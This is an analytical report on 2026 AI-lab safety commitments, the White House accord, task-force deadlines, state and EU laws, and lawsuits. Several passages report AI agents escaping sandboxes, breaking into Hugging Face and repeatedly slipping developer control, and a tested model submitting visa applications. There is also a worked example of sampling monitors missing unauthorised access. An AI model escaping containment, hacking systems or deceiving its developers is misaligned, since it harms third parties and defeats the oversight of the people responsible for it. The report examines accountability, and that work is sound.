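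The burdens on companies explain much of this division. Evaluators take up office space and staff time, and they may embarrass their host or leak something valuable. A company that slows down alone could fall behind its rivals. In a hypothetical case, the leading company is six months ahead of its closest rival and works at half speed for a year. If the rival keeps its pace, it makes twelve months of progress while the leader makes six, and the two end the year level. If both work at half speed, the leader keeps its six-month lead.

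Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. The example supports him only if both sides slow down and each can tell that the other has. Amodei compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but they can't measure the speed of a company's research that way. Evaluators inside each company might eventually be able to confirm it. If so, admitting evaluators, which Anthropic can do alone, would also help with a joint slowdown, which requires other companies.

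ABC News pointed out that the leading companies could, in theory, slow the development of their models at any time. But competition had driven much of the progress, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings. The calls to slow down were collective in this report's sense, because they described what the industry needed to do. A company could therefore call for coordination and keep going at full speed without breaking a promise.

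### OpenAI follows

Altman called Amodei's access proposal a "great idea" on social media and said OpenAI would follow suit. This is an individual commitment, since only OpenAI can keep or break it, but its content comes from Amodei's proposal. If Anthropic let evaluators read internal messages and OpenAI gave them a desk and a demonstration account, OpenAI could reasonably say it had followed suit, and a critic could reasonably say it hadn't.

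Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That concession will help critics, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to blame competition law for inaction inside the company.

OpenAI made one other costly announcement that month. It would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, and Altman put off the share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has gone public, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is ready to make those decisions, because OpenAI judges its own confidence. The delay may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about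 $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic's promise took effect at once, and Amodei reported in a November essay that embedded evaluators had begun work. The essay also proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary actions Anthropic had taken towards them. This is a sensible way to campaign for a law, because it answers the complaint that a company wants rules only for others, but the list is still Anthropic's own account of its conduct. ABC News reported no start date for OpenAI, so even if no evaluator had arrived by December, a critic would have had trouble calling OpenAI late.

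### What a badge does not settle

In September, more than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives signed an open letter titled "Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators". As the title suggests, they did not think access alone was enough. METR's two autumn reviews of Anthropic give an idea of which terms matter.

METR saw far more material for the November review than for the October one, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version, so the greater access helped METR more than it helped the public.

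This trade-off will probably recur with embedded evaluators. They see more of a company's secrets, so the company has better reasons to restrict what they publish. An evaluator might conclude that a company's monitoring misses a third of dangerous behaviour, but be allowed to publish only that conclusion and not the tests behind it. If the company disagrees, readers have to choose between two parties whose evidence they cannot see. The conclusion is still useful, because without it readers would have only the company's account.

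Who can end the arrangement also matters. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one, and a fixed term protects against that pressure. A company can follow Amodei's proposal in full, including the laptops, without giving evaluators this protection.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a different arrangement, an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks began before the September alarm. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Such a body could choose the testers and protect them from the companies they test, but in mid-September the three companies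 were still only discussing the idea.

### Six signatures on one page

On September 29, Trump met the companies at the White House and published a one-page text, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He also called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Trump also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul text, were not among the six companies.

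The accord is unusually clear about who has to act. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is weak by itself, because the signatories only "believe" it and it also covers companies that did not sign. The signatories make a stronger commitment in the closing lines, where they describe the controls and audits and then write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

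That sentence makes the accord a parallel commitment, so Google cannot answer a complaint about its missing auditor by pointing to Meta's. News reports describe the individual measures with verbs such as "must" and "mandates", which overstate the force of a voluntary text. But the exact verbs matter less because the closing sentence commits every signatory to the whole list.

The promise also applies "regardless of whether this is required of companies". The companies that signed the 2023 text said they intended to keep it until regulations covered much the same issues. The 2026 signatories set no such end point, and unlike Anthropic in its new safety policy, they did not make any of the four measures depend on what competitors do.

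None of the accord's measures limits the speed of frontier development, though Webindia123 reports that the meeting followed suggestions from technology executives to slow it or risk losing control. Amodei had argued that pacing needed coordination among rival companies with government help. The rivals and the government were both at the meeting, but they agreed on tasks that each company could do by itself. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The lack of a pacing clause doesn't prove that anyone blocked one, but it fits the pattern of the open letters, whose signatories found it easier to support a slowdown in general than to accept a particular one.

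### The four layers

The accord has four "layers of controls and audits", the first of which is the company's own controls. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It is also to ensure that its models do not hack into technical systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.

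The hacking clause is the closest thing in the accord to a promise of a result. If a signatory's model broke into another company's network, the victim would know and could quote the clause. The signatory might reply that it had promised controls and that controls sometimes fail. That would be a poor defence against a promise to *ensure* something, but the accord doesn't require any court or regulator to decide the point.

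The second layer is an internal team with enough power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. According to Duball's account of a New York Times report published on the day of the signing, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company did not heed them. Executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI had staff who could spot the problem but needed people with the power to stop the work.

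In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This wording lets the company decide what is intended. For example, if a company's AI agents run a million sessions a day and one session in 10,000 reaches a system it shouldn't, there are 100 such sessions a day. Monitoring designed to review a random 1% of sessions would catch about one of them, yet an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended. Responsible Care's certifiers could similarly overlook pollution.

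An auditor's independence also depends on money. Suppose an audit firm expects another $20 million in fees from an AI company and would lose all of it by writing a harsh report. If it writes a lenient report and someone later exposes the failure it overlooked, it loses $100 million in damages and departing clients. The lenient report is then more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. These figures are invented, but people have long worried about this incentive when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Publishing the audit would help because other experts could find what the auditor missed. It would also help if an outside body chose the auditor, as the standards body under discussion might.

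The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everybody else and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. A board has powers no journalist has, such as dismissing the chief executive, but it doesn't always prevail. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the shareholder votes that elect directors. Independent directors in that position can ask good questions, but their power depends on the person they may need to challenge.

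The accord's four layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but all the reports end up inside the company, and the public gets no document to read. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to ABC News that AI companies might measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. That works for airlines because everybody hears about a crash. An AI company's controls can fail without anyone outside noticing, and none of the four layers includes telling outsiders about such failures.

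### Anthropic's two promises side by side

The accord's third layer requires less than Anthropic had already promised. An auditor who visits once a year and checks that the monitoring is running would probably satisfy the accord, but not Anthropic's promise of ongoing, employee-like access. The same is true for OpenAI if it matches Anthropic's terms. But the accord also covers Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which Amodei's and Altman's promises for their own companies could not bind.

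Anthropic's own promise also progressed faster than the accord. It had a start date from the first day and a progress report by November, while the accord had no dates until December. The wording was not the only reason for this. Anthropic had chosen what to do, had worked with METR for months and was trying to persuade its competitors to do the same, so it had good reason to start quickly. An accord that six companies must agree on tends to be limited to what the least willing will accept and to follow the schedule of the slowest.

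A single company can make a more demanding promise because no other company has to agree to it, but it can also drop that promise on its own. This makes it useful to have the accord as well. If Anthropic ever stops using its outside evaluators, it will still owe the weaker duty under the accord, and the five competitors that share that duty would notice if it withdrew.

### "A start"

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do, and Amodei called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as a finished achievement, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Trump compared the page to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

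Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the text "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. The best argument for the pact is speed. A law may take years, and having six companies under four layers of checks is better than waiting for it, provided that they keep their commitments. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and on which Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had made an earlier House task force's principles obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

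Critics doubted that the companies had enough reason to honor the accord. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race's dynamics could reduce the harm. In Pascal's view, developers make the unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. This is the free-riding problem from the earlier example of six companies, and a morally binding accord reduces it only to the extent that each company cares about its reputation.

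The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but they did not promise to support a law that would do so. They also did not commit the government to anything comparable to their own duties, although the president also signed the document.

Trump's remarks to reporters are hard to reconcile with the third layer. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, because they are so complex. If outsiders cannot get into the models, an outside audit would be of little use. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that he was too pessimistic, at least about checking a company's reports. Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball noted that the list omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses.

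Huang told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one". The remark was friendly and probably not meant as a legal claim, but it contradicts the accord, which treats the six developers separately. That makes the accord useful to outsiders, who can ask each developer about its own controls, auditor and board committee.

### The government task force

The accord had no enforcement mechanism, but by October the White House had an AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. On October 13, Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that an incident at Anthropic had prompted the task force's first "action". A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had formally adopted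 its charter.

The visa case shows that the government could respond to one company's conduct when it wanted to, but it doesn't make the task force the accord's enforcer. Officials can react to an incident at any company, whether or not it has signed anything, and that is different from routinely checking that all six companies have hired auditors.

The task force came closer to that second role on December 3, when it met representatives of the signatories. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and that vice chairs Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson attended, along with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. SpaceX appeared in place of xAI, which it owns. The companies agreed to two deadlines, after 65 days without any.

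### December 31 and January 31

The White House published the dates that evening on one of its X accounts. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes much of the statement and gives the same dates as Stan's article. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation of the wording, since the White House did not define what would count as compliance.

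| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What would probably meet it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team exists, perhaps one the company already had | Whether the team can stop anything |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | When the auditor must finish, and who reads the result |
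| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for technical safety controls, with a roadmap and timeline | A public announcement | When the controls themselves must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Written standards | How high the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | A meeting, or arguably a serious attempt to hold one | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

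In the passages that Reuters quotes, the companies use their weakest wording for the board meeting, which they "will aim" to hold, whereas they "committed" to having the standards in place. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to all the measures, which would make every deadline a target. A company that misses a date in January may well prefer Faisal's version, but Reuters's is the better guide because it quotes the statement at greater length.

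Adding dates in December made the promise much easier to check, but the new statement also narrowed it. In September, the companies committed to implementing robust controls. In December, they agreed to announce by New Year's Eve how they would implement them and to have minimum standards a month later. As Faisal notes, there is still no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The September text called for a team with power, whereas the December statement calls only for companies to "form" a team. The commitment to outside review shrank from a partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in Webindia123's summary, to hiring "an external auditor". The short press statement may have compressed the original, and the September duties still stand, but people judging a company against a deadline will quote the December wording because it has the dates.

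A company could fully meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if it received the auditor's first findings in 2028 and showed them only to its board. Stan makes the same point about the missing end date. A stricter version would add one line giving the month by which the auditor must report and the part of the report that the company must publish.

Faisal also reports that the year-end commitments include roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to monitor. The September text helps somewhat by listing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A signatory that left one of these out of its December plan would have to explain the discrepancy.

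### Who will know on January 1

As worded, only one of the five commitments has to be met in public. Each company must announce its plan for internal controls, so on January 1 anyone will be able to check which companies have done so. A company can meet the other four, which are to form a team, hire an auditor, write standards and convene a committee, without telling anybody. Most of the six companies will presumably publicise what they have done, since they get little credit otherwise. Giving rivals the same duty and the same date adds pressure to do so, because a company that stays silent will look bad if the other five have named their auditors.

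The task force could ask the companies directly. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It does, because someone senior now knows the dates and can contact the companies. In Bovens's terms, the task force could serve as the forum that the 2023 and Seoul promises never had, provided that it questions the companies and passes judgement on their answers. At this meeting it acted more like a partner, as officials and companies together repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may be correct, but a forum that issues reassurances alongside the companies will find it harder to announce that one of them has failed.

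According to Faisal, the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum instead of separately. Officials will have fewer channels to manage, but the change could obscure each company's individual responsibility, which the accord made clear. For example, the forum could report that "the signatories" are making good progress when five have hired auditors and one has not. The forum would also have to speak for Nvidia and xAI, neither of which was a member at the end of 2024. Officials could keep the companies' progress distinct by asking for six separate answers.

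The dates also come from a White House statement about what the companies agreed to, whereas the companies' leaders signed the September text themselves. A company that wants to dispute a deadline could say the statement made its intentions sound firmer than they were. That argument would be embarrassing to make, and easy to prevent if each company published the same dates under its own name.

None of the five commitments was due yet on December 6. Three were due in 25 days and the other two in 56 days. No company was late in hiring its auditor, and any that had already hired one was early.

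## Laws that hold each company to its published safety framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as 16 companies had voluntarily promised to do in Seoul. A company that breaks its own framework could owe the state up to $1 million, whereas there is no penalty for missing the White House accord's December 31 deadline.

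### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set the thresholds, so the company still decides how demanding its framework is.

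A company can also change its framework. Suppose it has promised an outside test before every release. If it releases a model on March 1 without one, it has broken the law. But if it deletes the promise on February 27, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and it could release the untested model in the meantime. This would be risky, because the old promise would still be on its website and the law also bans misleading statements. A company that planned a few weeks ahead could avoid that risk by publishing the change before the release.

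The ban on misleading statements covers what a company tells people about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk and its compliance with its framework, so it applies to blog posts and interviews as well as the framework. The summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, if they justify the redactions.

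Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The public doesn't see these reports. OpenAI apparently did not have to file one when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

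The last point is less clear than KQED suggests. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion is for tests designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The lawyer would still have to prove deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to do from one break-in.

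Lawmakers weakened several of these provisions shortly before passing the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models used only inside the company. The state now receives confidential summaries instead.

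Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, although the law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers can sue an employer that retaliates against them. For the smallest company that needs a framework, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The cost of an investigation and a state's accusation that the company broke its word would probably matter more.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED after the break-in that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished. In August, OpenAI called for the law to go further, after lobbying against it the year before. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

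### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendments also define "large" by revenue instead of computing power.

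The main difference is that New York will have a regulator. The state's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If companies keep writing thresholds that nobody can measure, the department may be able to ask for better ones without a new law. It has long supervised banks and insurers but has much less experience testing AI models.

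The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on everyone who supplies general-purpose AI models in the EU, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

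The code is a parallel commitment, in which each signatory answers only for its own models. Independent experts drafted a single text, and each company decided whether to sign it. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

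Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while Meta has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright. The Commission can also count commitments under the code in a company's favour when setting a fine.

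| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the safety chapter |
| Who sees the framework? | The public | The public | The Commission's AI Office, and the public at most in summary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
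| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When enforcement could begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was injured, so it fits an incident like the one at Hugging Face far better than California's definition does. The public may learn less, though. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so by June 2026, but it could satisfy the code by giving one to the AI Office without publishing it.

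The European duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine AI developers for breaking them until August 2, 2026. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to judge the code by its enforcement.

### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Sam Altman had announced that it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

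OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project argued that a "high" cybersecurity rating made these safeguards mandatory and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI answered that the duty applied only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had shown no such autonomy, and its internal safety advisers had found none, so in its view the safeguards were not required. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the documents ambiguous.

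To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that the framework required the safeguards for this model and that OpenAI did not have them in place. If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. That would be difficult because OpenAI says no definitive test for it exists and relies on substitute measures. The Midas Project used this uncertainty to argue against OpenAI, pointing out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

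The good-faith exception would only partly help OpenAI, because it protects a company that made a reasonable but mistaken statement about its compliance and does not excuse a failure to comply. The court would still have to decide what the framework meant. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also hesitate to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 does not specify which approach a court should take.

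The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI nine months later, but over the Hugging Face break-in. Still, the allegation shows that the law lets a court decide disputes about OpenAI's framework. Before 2026, OpenAI could have settled such a dispute by announcing what it had meant.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The suits that followed the break-in rely mainly on older laws. On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

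This case depends on what OpenAI had told the public. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI said it ran its experiments under strict control, with constant oversight and in secure test environments. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

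To prove deception, California has to show that the assurances were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead them. The nuisance claim requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares, and a break-in at one company is less commonly described that way. The complaint is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested its allegations.

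OpenAI replied that the case appeared to single it out over a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also pointed to steps it had taken since the attack. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since other companies' models have also escaped. But it doesn't answer the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI told its customers that it was constantly watching its tests when it wasn't.

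The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants, as well as a court order and the surrender of profits. The fines would total $400,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, but $500 million if the judge counted each of 100,000 misled users instead.

Bonta probably had good reason not to build the case on SB 53. That law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the intruders at Hugging Face reached five customer datasets but did not kill anyone. The Unfair Competition Law does not require a catastrophic risk. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but SB 53 would make that illegal only if the policies were part of the published framework.

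Under the older law, a false claim about the present ("we monitor our tests") is easier to attack than a broken promise about the future. To treat a broken promise as fraud, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company never intended to keep it. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power would be hard to challenge this way, because OpenAI could say that it meant the pledge in 2023 and still had time to fulfil it. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with anything in its framework, whatever it intended.

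Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, had already sued OpenAI over the break-in on September 29. Its case concerns OpenAI's conduct more than any safety promise. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST relies on the Unfair Competition Law and California's computer-access statute. LASST is suing on its own behalf because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident, and it wants an injunction against further unauthorised access.

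LASST has to prove that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI will presumably answer that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, but LASST still has to show what OpenAI's staff knew. The earlier escapes that Bonta describes could help LASST show this.

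In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, again under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. The plaintiffs contend that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they predict.

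The plaintiffs will probably have to make a case against each of the five companies. Suing them together does not make them jointly responsible for everything, and a practice that is unlawful at one company is not automatically unlawful at another. The plaintiffs in this suit also ask a judge to decide whether an entire industry's way of developing AI is unfair, which is a much larger question than whether OpenAI misdescribed its tests.

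### Florida's request to stop new models

On June 1, 2026, before the break-in, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally over the dangers of ChatGPT. The complaint has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and breaches of the state's deceptive trade practices law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

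On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The limit on new models is closer to a pause than anything the companies have agreed to among themselves, although it would apply only to OpenAI.

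Florida's original suit against OpenAI attacks the claim that ChatGPT is safe. In support of the injunction, Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Such an admission isn't a promise that a company can break, but it can help show that the company's reassurances were false or that waiting for a trial would be dangerous.

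A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction normally considers whether Florida is likely to win the main case, whether there would be harm that a later judgment could not repair, and what the public interest requires. To prove fraudulent misrepresentation at trial, the state would also have to show that OpenAI knew its statements were false. Even a judge who accepted all this might hesitate to halt a company's research nationwide over one state's consumer protection claim. OpenAI does not have to stop unless the court grants Uthmeier's request.

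### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Companies that can be fined for breaking a promise have a reason to promise less. Suppose a company releases ten models a year and has a 5% chance of accidentally missing the outside test before each one. If it promises an outside test "before every release" in its framework, it should expect an average of one violation every two years, or up to $500,000 a year in fines. It should expect almost none if it instead promises a test "where appropriate". The fine is small for a company of this size, but its lawyers will know that the vaguer wording costs nothing.

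The timing of some changes fits this explanation. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its narrower reading of the Preparedness Framework the same month.

But much of the weakening came too early for SB 53 to explain it. Google had turned some safeguards into industry recommendations, and OpenAI had added its clause about competitors, months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Holden Karnofsky also began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite before then. Competition and the difficulty of the promised safeguards explain these changes at least as well as the possibility that the companies saw regulation coming. Companies also write vaguely when nobody can fine them, as they did in the Dumfries House Principles.

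SB 53 may have pushed xAI to firm up its safety framework. After missing two deadlines and publishing a tentative first version, the company issued a revision two days before the law took effect and said it complied. Complying does not make the framework's thresholds any better, but xAI now risks a penalty if it leaves the framework unfinished.

Legal minimums put some limit on how little a company can promise. A large developer in California has to address every subject on the law's list, including thresholds and the security of model weights. The minimum is still low. Nolan reports the view of Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, that a company need only choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. The European code goes further, because signatories commit to measures they did not write and have to satisfy the AI Office that they are following them. Signatories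 have more to lose from a breach than developers in California do, and less freedom to avoid one by weakening the wording of their commitments.

Companies can also move their more ambitious promises out of the framework that the law holds them to. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for SB 53 separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has ordinary reasons to do so, since a regulator wants a stable document and Anthropic often revises its policy. But if only the compliance framework counts under the law, Anthropic's legal duty to follow its framework does not cover a promise that appears only in the policy. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to what the company tells people about that promise.

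The lawsuits may discourage candour more than they discourage promises. Florida quotes OpenAI's admissions, and the four nonprofits quote warnings that executives gave voluntarily, some of them years ago. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Lawyers at other companies might conclude that disclosing nothing is safer. But California's case against OpenAI suggests that disclosing too little is also risky, because the evidence includes the gap between the 27 incidents OpenAI published and the more than 80 it admitted to investigators.
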